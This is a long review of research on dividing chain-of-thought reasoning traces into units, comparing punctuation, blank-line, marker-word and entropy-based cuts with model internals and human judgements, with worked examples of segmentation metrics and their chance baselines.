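# Natural units of thought in chain-of-thought reasoning: what model internals show

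## What a unit of thought would be, and how it could be found

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. At first, users got this text by asking for it, for instance by telling the model to think step by step. Reasoning models write it without being asked. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards chains of thought ending in correct answers, and Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) note in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the rewarded chains are often longer. Twenty responses to hard mathematics questions that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

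A trace is the full text of one chain of thought. Researchers who want to study, monitor or reward parts of a trace first cut it into steps, which are stretches of text that they treat as single units. A boundary is the point where one step ends and the next begins, and a segmentation is a complete division of a trace into consecutive steps. Most segmentations follow the layout of the text. Du and colleagues, for example, informally describe steps as the stretches between line breaks or punctuation marks. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether its computation comes in units, and whether those units match the steps in the text.

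A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (48 in the model Bogdan and colleagues used). Every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation, or hidden state. Layers contain attention heads, which give each earlier token a weight and bring information from those tokens to the current one. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token, samples one, appends it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is a forward pass.

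Researchers find out what activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the trace from the activations. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a simple probe predicts the property well, the activations hold that information in an easily accessible form. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

### Why the cut matters

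Nothing in this architecture marks a unit larger than the token. The same layers run in the same order for the word "Wait" as for the digit 7. If a model works in larger units, it learned them in training, so researchers have to look for them.

Some computations probably stretch over many tokens. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports theoretical and experimental results that tie the number of reasoning steps a model can carry out without writing them out to its number of layers. Any longer computation has to pass through the text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board each time. Attention heads do read activations at earlier tokens, but the model could recompute all of those activations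 from the text, so only the tokens carry the work forward. The person at the whiteboard may also do several sums mentally and write down only the last result, or use a private shorthand. Someone who divides the writing into steps may therefore miss the places where the work itself divides.

A single forward pass produces one token in a computation that can span thousands. Bogdan and colleagues call it too fine a unit for models that read their own output. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly reject single tokens because one token has too little context to show what kind of reasoning the model is doing.

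The whole trace is too coarse a unit. In one response to a competition geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two self-checking steps that read almost alike. They had the model continue many times from just before each step and from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer, which was correct. The first step made no difference. The second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of one point, raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. Scoring the trace as a whole would hide that difference, and so would grouping the second step with neighbouring steps that had no effect.

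Many researchers use the sentence as their unit. Bogdan and Macar, in an Alignment Forum post adapted from the *Thought Anchors* paper, point out that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens and that a sentence often states one proposition. According to the paper, paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps. The post presents sentences only as a reasonable starting point, but a programme of sentence-level analysis has since grown from it. In slides for the follow-up study, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) still list the unit of analysis, with a question mark, among the things that make reasoning models hard to interpret. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing definitions of a step and found no consensus.

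There may be no single right size for a unit of thought. *When2Think* (2026) groups reasoning steps into "thoughts", each a run of several steps that follow one line of argument. Words such as "Alternatively" signal the move to the next thought. A method that finds thoughts and one that finds steps could disagree at most boundaries and both be right.

### Four senses of "natural"

A claim to have found the natural units of a trace can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

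A unit of thought can be natural in the sense that people agree on where its boundaries lie. Sometimes they roughly do. For *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two graduate students independently annotated the transitions in mathematical reasoning and reached a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But not all published agreement figures measure agreement on boundaries. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), the annotators all labeled segments that one author had marked by hand, so their agreement covers only the labels. Agreement among readers also doesn't show that the model's internal process has the same boundaries. *SafeRBench* (2025) defines its "micro-thought chunk" as a unit of that process, but its instructions for finding chunks refer only to the text. They require one purpose per chunk and rule out cutting at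 every heading or bullet point.

A stricter sense requires the boundary to show up in the model's internals without the analyst having put it there. Otherwise the finding risks being circular. Harrasse and colleagues split traces into sentences by punctuation and read the activation only at the last token of each sentence, so any changes they find must fall at the end of a sentence. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reads activations at the token just before each "Step" marker in the text. Its probes recognise the activations that precede Step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and the activations differ from one step number to the next, which suggests that they encode more than the fact that a marker is coming. But because the markers were already in the text, the result leaves open whether the same divisions would appear in a trace without them.

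*ROM* (2026) tested probes for solution boundaries in reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B. With controls for position and wording, the probes were right about 85% of the time. A classifier using only words and word pairs was right 63% of the time. A classifier using only position did no better than chance, and neither did probes trained on shuffled boundaries. The activations therefore contained information about these boundaries beyond the surrounding wording. GPT-4o, another language model, had proposed the boundaries, so the experiment confirmed an existing way of dividing the traces rather than discovering a new one.

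A stretch of text can also be defined as a unit by what it does, if it acts as a whole on the reasoning that follows. Removing or replacing it changes that reasoning, while changing only half of it breaks the effect. This is a causal claim, so neither a reader's judgement nor a probe can settle it.

The last sense is that the boundary stays in the same place when the formatting changes, because a boundary that moves with the layout reflects the layout rather than the reasoning. Blank lines are the most common place to cut, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that they can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a list of cases or a derivation that runs over several lines. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) identifies the same problem with line breaks and uses a language model to place the boundaries instead. This removes the dependence on layout, but the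 boundaries can then vary between runs. According to *Reasoning Jury*, a model that segments a long trace tends to cut it differently each time.

A short invented trace shows how the four can come apart. A club has 18 members, each pays 7 euros, and the club spends 50 euros on a hall. How much is left? The model writes:

1. The club has 18 members and each pays 7 euros.
2. I will take 20 × 7 and subtract the extra.
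3. 20 × 7 = 140 and 2 × 7 = 14, so the fees come to 140 − 14 = 126.
4. Let me check: 18 × 7 = 126, good.
5. The hall costs 50, so 126 − 50 = 76 euros remain.

Most readers would put a boundary before sentence 5, where the reasoning moves from the fees to the rent. They might well disagree about whether the check in sentence 4 is a separate step.

Now suppose that the activations change most sharply in the middle of sentence 3, once the model has written both 140 and 14 and only a subtraction remains. No reader would divide the text there, and an analyst who read activations only at full stops would miss the change.

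Effects could give yet another picture. Delete sentence 4 and the answer stays at 76, so a stretch that looks like a step does no work. Replace the plan in sentence 2 with a different one, say 10 × 7 plus 8 × 7, and the whole of sentence 3 changes with it, so these two sentences behave as one unit across a full stop. (The answer is again 76. A step can govern the text that follows and leave the result alone, so a claim about effects has to name the effect.)

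If a rule cuts at line breaks, the number of steps depends on formatting. The rule splits sentence 3 into three steps if each equation is on its own line, but leaves the entire trace as one step if everything is in a single paragraph.

### Comparing two segmentations

To find out whether internal boundaries match human ones, researchers need to measure how well two segmentations agree. They have borrowed the usual measures from older work on dividing documents and dialogues into topics.

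For example, a human reader might place boundaries in a 12-sentence trace after sentences 3, 7 and 10, while a detector that works from activations might place them after 3, 6, 10 and 11. A boundary could fall in any of the 11 gaps between sentences. The end of the trace does not count, because every method would get it right, which would inflate all scores. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020) makes this point about text segmentation in general.

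Precision is the share of the detector's boundaries that match a human boundary. Recall is the share of human boundaries that the detector finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. With exact matching, the detector has two hits, after sentences 3 and 10, so its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 0.57.

Exact matching counts the detector's boundary after sentence 6 as an error, although it is only one sentence off. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) objects that near misses are also common among human coders and reflect the difficulty of the task more than any mistake by the coder. The common remedy is a tolerance window. If a boundary may be off by one sentence, and each human boundary can be matched to only one of the detector's, then the detector's boundary after sentence 6 matches the human boundary after sentence 7. The detector's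 boundary after sentence 11 stays unmatched because the human boundary after sentence 10 already has a match. Precision is now 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86.

*When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025), a study of topic boundaries in dialogue, uses a looser rule that allows several detected boundaries to match the same human one. The boundary after 11 also counts under this rule because it is next to 10, so the detector gets a perfect score.

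These scores mean little unless compared with those from random guessing. Four boundaries placed at random among the 11 gaps would exactly match 4 × 3/11, or about 1.1, of the three human boundaries on average. The table gives the average F1 of such guesses under each rule.

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 of the detector | Average F1 of four random boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
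| Within one sentence, one-to-one | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Within one sentence, several may match | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The tolerance helps the guesser more than the detector, because nine of the 11 gaps lie on a human boundary or next to one. With one-to-one matching, about 41% of all random placements match or beat the detector's 0.86. One short trace is therefore not enough to tell this detector from random guessing, and a high F1 with tolerance means little without a chance baseline.

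The same problem occurs with real dialogues. On three collections of them, Coen placed as many boundaries as the human annotators had, but at random, and obtained tolerant F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.68. Boundaries at fixed intervals scored about the same. Changing the number of boundaries a method placed affected its score more than switching methods did. Coen concludes that a topic boundary exists only relative to a chosen level of detail, and recommends reporting the ratio of predicted to human boundaries alongside F1. In the toy example, that ratio is 4 to 3. A detector that placed a boundary at all 11 gaps, without distinguishing between them, would have an F1 of 0.43 with exact matching and 0.90 under the loosest rule.

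Two other scores, Pk and WindowDiff, slide a window along the text and count the places where the segmentations disagree. According to *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024), these two and F1 are the most common measures in the field.

Some methods label each sentence with a phase, which can recur later in the trace, instead of marking boundaries. These labels are often compared with human ones using normalised mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing the detector's labels reduces uncertainty about the human labels. The usual normalisation divides it by the average information content of the two labellings, giving a score from 0, where neither labelling helps predict the other, to 1, where each completely determines the other. The score depends only on which sentences share a label, not on what the labels are called.

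This measure also gives inflated scores to segmentations that cut too finely, as Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) show in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. If each segment of the 12-sentence trace counts as its own label, the detector scores 0.83 against the human reader. A labelling that puts every sentence in its own group still scores 0.71, even though it carries no information about the reader's choices. One correction is to subtract the average score of random labellings with the same group sizes, which brings the sentence-by-sentence score down to zero.

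## Steps as rules and human readers mark them

Belkhiter and colleagues distinguish four usual ways of dividing a trace into steps: cutting at every token or sentence, cutting at paragraph breaks, instructing the model to write a special marker between steps, and asking a language model to divide the trace afterwards. Some researchers also cut at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", which tend to begin a new part of the argument.

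### The usual rules

A short invented trace shows how much the choice matters. Eight full-price tickets cost 96 euros, and children pay half. What do three adults and two children pay? The model writes:

> Let me find the price of one ticket: 96 / 8 = 12.
>
> So five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60, which seems like a lot.
>
> Wait, children pay half. Two of the five are children, so the total is
>
> 3 × 12 + 2 × 6 = 48.
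>
> That looks right.

| Rule | Units | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence punctuation | 5 | After every full stop |
| Blank lines | 5 | At every blank line, including the one inside the fourth sentence |
| Blank lines after a full stop | 4 | As above, but the equation stays with the words that introduce it |
| Sentences that open with "So" or "Wait" | 3 | Before the second and third sentences |
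| Clauses with different roles | 7 | After every full stop, and also inside the first and second sentences |

The first two rules give the same number of units but put one of the boundaries in a different place.

Splitting a trace at sentence punctuation can make units too small or too large. Belkhiter and colleagues object that a step in a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. One sentence can also combine different kinds of step, like the second in the ticket trace, which gives a result and then doubts it. This matters for grading, because a calculation can be wrong in a way that a plan or an expression of doubt cannot. *ReasoningFlow*, which presents a scheme for annotating traces, reports that between 24% and 51% of the errors flagged by process reward models, which are classifiers trained to judge individual steps, were in units that only planned or reflected.

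Belkhiter and colleagues note that blank lines are a popular way to separate steps because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ put them between thoughts without being told to. PRM800K, a large set of human verdicts on individual steps, also relied on paragraph breaks. *Reasoning Jury* reports that this rule becomes unreliable when a model mostly uses single line breaks or seldom breaks lines, so it cuts only at blank lines that follow sentence-ending punctuation. The first pass in *ReasoningFlow* also requires the next paragraph to start with a capital letter.

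The "paragraphs" this rule produces are short, averaging between 28 and 46 tokens in the traces that Belkhiter and colleagues collected from three models. The sentences that Bogdan and colleagues analysed average about 29 tokens, so paragraphs in one study and sentences in another may be nearly the same size. The number of units per trace varies far more. One 14-billion-parameter model averaged 14 blank-line steps for a grade-school problem and 469 for a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition.

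Marker words depend less on layout. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, built a parser that starts a new step at phrases such as "Wait", "So", "However" and "Let me verify". It joins any fragment shorter than 100 characters to the next one, because two markers in quick succession often belong to a single argument. The markers have to fit the model, so Banfi and colleagues drew up a separate list for each model.

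These habits differ enough that Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, could train a classifier to identify which of 12 models had written a trace. The classifier used the wording of sentence openings and the order in which different kinds of opening occur, and it was right 80% of the time, against 8% for guessing.

The same marker can also introduce anything from a small check to a change of strategy. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge 1,294 passages that began with "Wait" or a similar phrase, all from answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It judged that the answering model was rechecking one calculation or claim in 85% of them and abandoning its strategy in only 1.6%. The proportions were almost the same for openings such as "Alternatively, perhaps". Splitting the text at every "Wait" therefore yields mostly small checks, and the word alone is not enough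 to identify changes of approach.

Instructing the model to mark its own steps has costs of its own. Belkhiter and colleagues consider it unreliable, because developers do not train models for this task, and it makes them write extra tokens. (They mention cuts based on the model's uncertainty too, and object that these often separate equations that belong together.)

A second model that divides the trace afterwards can take meaning into account, but it cuts differently from run to run and may alter the text. *Reasoning Jury* warns of such alterations, and the *ReasoningFlow* team saw them when it asked language models to segment whole traces. The pieces often failed to match the original, and some ran to more than 10,000 characters. The team now cuts by rule first and has a model divide only the resulting chunks. An alignment program then matches any altered pieces to the original wording.

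### Do the cuts fall where the content changes?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, tested blank lines as step boundaries by checking how many mental processes each paragraph contained. They listed 17 processes, such as deductive reasoning, hypothesis generation and checking one's own work, and assigned them to more than 277,000 paragraphs from mathematical traces. Experts labelled about 9,800 of these, and a language model labelled the rest with a prompt tuned to match the experts. Of all the paragraphs, 82.2% contained exactly one process, and few contained more than two.

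This result shows that blank-line paragraphs are fairly pure, but it is weak evidence that they are complete. Two neighbouring paragraphs might each hold half of one deduction, and both would still count as pure. Cutting every paragraph in half would probably raise the score. The score also depends on the list of processes, because merging the 17 into broader categories can only increase the share of paragraphs with a single label.

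Chen and colleagues also divided 100 randomly chosen traces into sentences rather than paragraphs. This produced about 1.63 times as many units, which fits the finding that the paragraphs are short. The main differences between successful and unsuccessful traces stayed broadly the same, so studies that count how often a kind of reasoning occurs may depend little on how the traces are divided. The choice of division does matter for a study of where one unit ends, because that study measures the location of the boundary.

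Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, tested whether blank lines mark transitions between steps. They took 20 traces from each of two training datasets, s1K-1.1 and OpenThoughts3, and picked 10 blank lines in each trace. For each blank line, they paired the text just before it with the text just after it, and the beginning of the preceding step with its end. Each passage was about 35 tokens long. Three language models judged whether the second passage in each pair continued the first or made a transition, and the majority decided.

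| Dataset | Transitions across a blank line | Transitions within a step |
|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 33.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 28.0% | 1.0% |

Transitions are thus far more common at blank lines than inside steps, and Hwang and colleagues call the blank line a simple and reliable proxy. But about two thirds of the blank lines marked no transition. Measured against the judges' transitions, blank lines have a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.93 on s1K-1.1. The F1 is about 0.49 there and about 0.43 on OpenThoughts3. At these rates, a stretch without a transition averages three to three and a half paragraphs.

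Even the high recall may be partly an artefact of short steps. A step must have at least 70 tokens to contain two separate 35-token passages, and the steps that Belkhiter and colleagues measured averaged no more than 46. If the steps in these datasets are about as short, the beginning and end passages will often mostly overlap, leaving the judges little chance of seeing a transition between them. The judges were also all language models, so the figures do not show where people would see a change of meaning.

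Together, these two studies suggest that blank lines divide the reasoning too finely. Most paragraphs contain one kind of reasoning, and most neighbouring paragraphs continue the same thought. An internal signal that marked only the real transitions would therefore skip about two thirds of the blank lines, and a researcher who used blank lines as the standard would wrongly count those as errors.

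Banfi and colleagues checked their marker-based parser against a segmentation by the language model GPT-5 Mini, using 545 traces that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for GPQA questions. The parser produced about 62 steps per trace. Of these steps, 91.5% matched, 8.4% should have been divided further, and fewer than 0.1% were too small. Errors were spread unevenly across traces, and in about 13% of traces more than a tenth of the steps were wrong.

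The agreement is impressive, but the parser and GPT-5 Mini are not independent. Banfi and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, along with human inspection, to choose the parser's marker words. If GPT-5 Mini relies on words like "Therefore" to identify where a step begins, a parser built on those words will match it well whether or not the reasoning divides there. The check supports using the parser in place of GPT-5 Mini to save compute, which was its purpose.

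Banfi and colleagues had first tried to find boundaries from meaning alone. They converted sentences into embeddings, vectors that place sentences of similar meaning close together, and looked for groups of related neighbouring sentences. They tried several clustering methods and a search for the best overall division, but none gave boundaries stable enough to use. The groups often reflected sentence length and recurring connecting words more than the content of the reasoning. The researchers conclude that the problem is "underdetermined" because two adjacent sentences may be separate steps in a derivation, fragments of one calculation, or a step and a phrase that connects it to the next.

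Lee and colleagues identified marker phrases without writing a list by hand. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight sets of problems and looked at the first three words of every sentence. They counted an opening as a marker if it appeared in at least 100 traces and at least three problem sets, and if all its words were common. This left 5,464 markers, each of which starts a new unit that runs until the next marker. They then grouped the markers by meaning into seven "operators". For example, "let me think" marks the start of a new operation, "wait, no" marks backtracking, and "so the answer" marks a conclusion. All seven operators appear in traces from every model.

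In a test, three language models sorted 350 units into the seven groups with 70% to 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 14%. They worked from descriptions of the groups and a dozen typical openings for each, so they could have done much of the sorting by matching words. Lee and colleagues had also chosen seven groups because that number gave the best agreement with one of the three models. More importantly, the models received units that the rule had already cut, so their accuracy shows that the openings fall into recognisable kinds, but not that the units end in the right places.

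### Units from the study of human texts

Linguists were dividing texts into units long before reasoning models existed. In Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1988, the smallest units are elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses. "The hall was cold because the heating had failed" contains two, and the second gives the cause of the first. Cause is one of more than 20 relations in the theory, which also include condition and elaboration. Usually one unit in a pair is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is a satellite that supports it. Each pair can combine with its neighbours into a larger unit, until the whole text forms a tree.

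*ReasoningFlow* adapts the idea to traces. Its basic unit is the sentence, but annotators divide a sentence when its clauses play different roles. The instructions name four cases in which to do so:

- a plan followed by a colon and the calculation that carries it out
- an established fact followed by an inference from it
- a result followed by a comment on whether it is plausible
- an assumption followed by its consequence

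They also list cases that should not be split: headings, transition words, blocks of equations, and sentences that state a conclusion first and then the reason for it. Other sentences can be split only at punctuation, so although this scheme defines units by their role, it also depends on how the text is written. "Assuming a equals 1, the sum is 5" makes two units, while "The sum is 5 assuming a equals 1" might make one.

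Each unit in the model's text gets one of eight labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Annotators then link units with 14 kinds of relation. Some show how one unit follows from another, some connect a plan to its execution or to a plan that replaces it, some mark approval or doubt, and the rest mark whether a later unit supports or contradicts an earlier one. In the ticket trace, the plan to find the price leads to the calculation of 12 euros, which leads to the total of 60. "Seems like a lot" marks doubt about the 60, the new total of 48 contradicts the 60, and "That looks right" marks approval of the 48.

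The older schemes were designed for edited prose such as newspaper articles and essays, and *ReasoningFlow* gives several reasons why they fit traces badly. The first is that they have few relations for moves such as verifying a sum or declaring a paragraph wrong, because writers of finished texts rarely make them. Rhetorical Structure Theory also divides inference among relations such as cause, explanation and summary, though these differences hardly matter for checking whether an inference is correct.

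The order of the text is another problem. A model writes its trace from left to right without revising, as in improvised speech, so each unit can depend only on earlier ones. An essay writer can go back and put the conclusion first, so that the opening depends on what comes later.

Reasoning traces also fit poorly into the tree structures used to annotate other kinds of text. In a Rhetorical Structure Theory tree, links may not cross, so every larger unit is a continuous stretch of text. Fitting the *ReasoningFlow* annotations into such a tree would require deleting about 42.6% of the links. Schemes for argumentative essays also use trees, with every premise leading up to one main claim, but traces contain a lot of material that leads nowhere. Among the steps that the *ReasoningFlow* researchers' automatic judge considered wrong in traces from reasoning models, 79.6% had no connection to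 the final answer, mostly because the model had dropped that approach or corrected the mistake.

The crossing links are a problem for segmentation in general. A model may compute a value, work on something else for 50 sentences, and then return to check the value. The calculation and the check belong together in content, but any unit of consecutive sentences that contains both must also contain everything in between. A boundary detector could correctly find where the check starts and ends without showing which calculation it belongs to.

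*ReasoningFlow* also compared its links with a measure of influence inside the model. Following Bogdan and colleagues, the researchers blocked a model's attention to one step and recorded how much the token probabilities in each later step changed. If the discourse links reflect how the model computes, linked pairs of steps should show large changes. The measure predicted links better than chance, but no better than linking each step to its nearest predecessors. The researchers examined 30 of the strongest influences that had no matching link and attributed only 23% to annotation errors.

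This is evidence against a close match between the structure readers see and the one the model uses, with two reservations. First, a language model supplied the links, and they agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (an F1 of 0.65 on the human-annotated traces). Second, the experiment tested connections between steps, so the step boundaries could still be right even if readers and the model connect the steps differently.

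Researchers in mathematics education have used much larger units. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems and divided the recordings into episodes, which are long stretches of one kind of activity. His categories were reading, analysis, exploration, planning, implementation and verification. An episode can contain dozens of sentences. It ends when the solver changes activity, so a new equation or even a new result does not end it.

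*ReasoningFlow* describes a comparable scheme for DeepSeek-R1, in which the model restates the problem, works out an initial solution, reconsiders it one or more times, and settles on an answer. These broad phases contain smaller activities. *ReasoningFlow* counts an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a complete answer. Most of the 19.1 fall inside the initial solution, so a division into phases doesn't show them, but splitting the trace at every check would break up the solution.

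### How people divide a story

Psychologists have studied how people perceive boundaries most directly in work on event segmentation. In a typical experiment, people watch a film or listen to a story and press a key whenever, in the words of one set of instructions, "one natural and meaningful unit ends and another begins". The instructions do not specify how large a unit should be. Researchers then average the responses of many people and treat the moments when unusually many pressed the key as consensus boundaries.

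According to an influential explanation, people notice boundaries between events when their predictions fail. Someone listening to a story about a dinner expects dishes and conversation. When the characters get into a taxi, those expectations fail, and the listener infers that a new event has begun. If this explanation is right, language models might be sensitive to the same boundaries, since they are trained to predict text.

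In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3, which predates reasoning models, divides stories into events as people do. They asked it to copy out three stories word for word, starting a new line at each new event, and compared its line breaks with the consensus of human listeners. For "Pieman", a story of seven and a half minutes, GPT-3 produced 23 events, while the consensus of 205 people had 19 boundaries on first listening and 20 on the second. GPT-3 divided the two longer stories far more often than the consensus did, with 88 events against 43 in one and 139 against 30 in the other.

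Agreement between two segmentations was measured by the share of sentence breaks on which they differ. GPT-3 differed from the "Pieman" consensus at about 25% of breaks, significantly fewer than its boundaries would have with the sentences in random order. On average, it was also closer to the consensus than individual listeners were.

The measure used in that last comparison favours anyone who marks few boundaries. One listener marked 86 sentence breaks in "Pieman", so the story has at least that many. The consensus has only 19 boundaries, so someone who never pressed the key would have differed from it at no more than 22% of the breaks, and would have beaten GPT-3. Many of the listeners who did worse than GPT-3 may just have pressed the key more often. The test against random order keeps the number of boundaries fixed, so it is the better evidence that GPT-3 placed its boundaries in sensible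 positions.

Michelmann and colleagues also recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to a new line at each point in the copied story, and compared it with the share of people who pressed the key at that moment. The two were significantly but modestly correlated; the highest correlation was 0.37. This comparison does not require anyone to decide how many boundaries there are. The result still shows only that GPT-3 could recognise event boundaries in someone else's story when asked to mark them, so it leaves open whether a model's own computation divides at such points while it reasons.

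### How far readers agree

Disagreement between human readers limits how well any internal signal can match human step boundaries. If two careful readers divide a trace differently, a detector that agrees perfectly with one will score lower against the other.

The listeners in the event studies disagreed widely about how many boundaries there were. For "Pieman", individuals marked an average of 26 sentence breaks, with a range of 3 to 86. If the 86 breaks included all 3 marked by theıother listener, the two would not contradict each other about the main events, but the F1 between them would be 0.07. In the story where the consensus had 30 boundaries, the average listener marked 72.5. A listener who marked that many, including all 30, would reach an F1 of only 0.59 with exact matching.

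These were ordinary people given a deliberately open instruction, and trained annotators with a detailed guide should do better. For traces, however, most published figures measure agreement on labels. *ReasoningFlow* reports some of the highest. Four of its authors annotated 31 traces that were already divided into segments, with two annotators per trace. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.89 for the type of each unit and 0.92 for the links.

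The labels can depend on who assigns them. When experts and a language model labelled the same paragraphs for Chen and colleagues, the kappa was 0.81 over all paragraphs but only 0.59 when every category counted equally, because agreement was poor on the rarer categories. Belkhiter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same 1,000 steps five times, and its labels agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.78. They agreed less with the labels of the larger GPT-4o (0.60) and two other models (0.46 and 0.39). A model's consistency with itself is therefore a poor guide to whether another annotator would assign the same labels. This matters for the checks on blank lines and marker words, where language models supplied the reference.

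Even the best evidence on boundaries in traces is still limited. Two graduate students marking transitions in mathematical reasoning reached a kappa of 0.74, one of the few figures for people who worked independently. *ReasoningFlow* compares a person's segmentation with a model's. In 95.6% of the cases where the two differed, one had divided a sentence that the other left whole. The model made the finer cut about twice as often as the person. *ReasoningFlow* also examined how these differences affected the links between units and found the overall structure mostly compatible.

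As with the story listeners, much of the disagreement is about the level of detail. The method may explain some of this, since a scheme that never allows a unit longer than a sentence leaves little room for other kinds of disagreement. But if the pattern holds more widely, detectors shouldn't be judged against a single human segmentation. Researchers could instead ask many people to divide the same traces, record the share who mark each gap, and test whether an internal signal is stronger where that share is higher. A signal that rose only at the boundaries nearly everyone marks would count as a partial match at a coarse level, while one that also rose at the minor boundaries would match at a finer level.

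## Boundaries marked by the model's uncertainty

People may perceive event boundaries where their predictions fail, and researchers can look for something similar in a language model by splitting a trace where the model's prediction of the next token was weak. This assumes that each token within a unit is easy to predict from the ones before it, while several continuations are plausible at the end of a unit. The method needs no list of marker words and does not depend directly on layout.

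### Entropy and surprise

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). Surprise is −log p for the token that actually appears, so entropy is the average surprise over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

The first row of the table could be the position after "18 × 7 =", and the second could be the start of a new sentence. The logarithms are natural.

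| Probabilities of the possible tokens | Entropy | Surprise at the likeliest token | Surprise at the least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4.61 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

The two measures can disagree. If the model writes the 1% token in the first row, surprise is very high although entropy is low, so a rule based on surprise would place a boundary there but a rule based on entropy would not.

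### Forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is about that of a coin toss (0.69). Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

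Wang, Yu and colleagues call the fifth of tokens where the model is most uncertain "forking tokens", because the reasoning can branch there. They tested this by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it only at forking tokens hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. They also trained models by reinforcement learning using only the forking tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

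Uncertain tokens affect where the reasoning goes, but there are far too many of them for each to start a new step. If one token in five is uncertain, a typical sentence of 29 tokens contains about six. The pattern is also mostly present before the model is trained on reasoning. When Wang, Yu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, about 87% of the high-entropy positions were the same.

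*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy, and that the high-entropy tokens are mainly transition words. But its chart of high-entropy tokens includes only complete English words, so digits and symbols could not have appeared in it.

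### AdaptiveStep

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, cut a solution wherever the probability the model had given to the token it wrote fell below a threshold. To set the threshold, they sampled 30 solutions per problem from a model fine-tuned for mathematics, pooled the token probabilities, and chose the value that about 2% of tokens fell below. This makes the average step about 50 tokens long. They chose 2% by analogy with human thinking, citing Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of it.

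Liu and colleagues counted which kinds of token fell below the threshold, for one model built on Mistral and another built on Llama.

| Kind of token | Mistral: share of tokens | Mistral: share of cuts | Llama: share of tokens | Llama: share of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical formula | 3.9% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Conjunction | 20.5% | 29.0% | 21.0% | 23.5% |
| Noun | 15.4% | 11.0% | 14.8% | 7.4% |
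| Punctuation | 26.9% | 4.6% | 28.4% | 14.9% |
| Line break | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

In both models, cuts fall in formulas more than five times as often as they would if they were spread evenly across all tokens, so many of them come where a reader would not divide the text. For example, if the model writes "they have 3 + 3 = 6 points" and is uncertain about the 6, the step ends after the 6 and the next one starts with "points".

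Fewer cuts than expected fall on line breaks in the Mistral model, and almost three times as many as expected do in the Llama model, so the link between uncertainty and layout varies between models. Even when few cuts fall on line breaks, they can still fall near the beginnings of lines. The model may predict a line break with high probability but spread its probability over many candidates for the next word, and the cut then falls one word into the new line.

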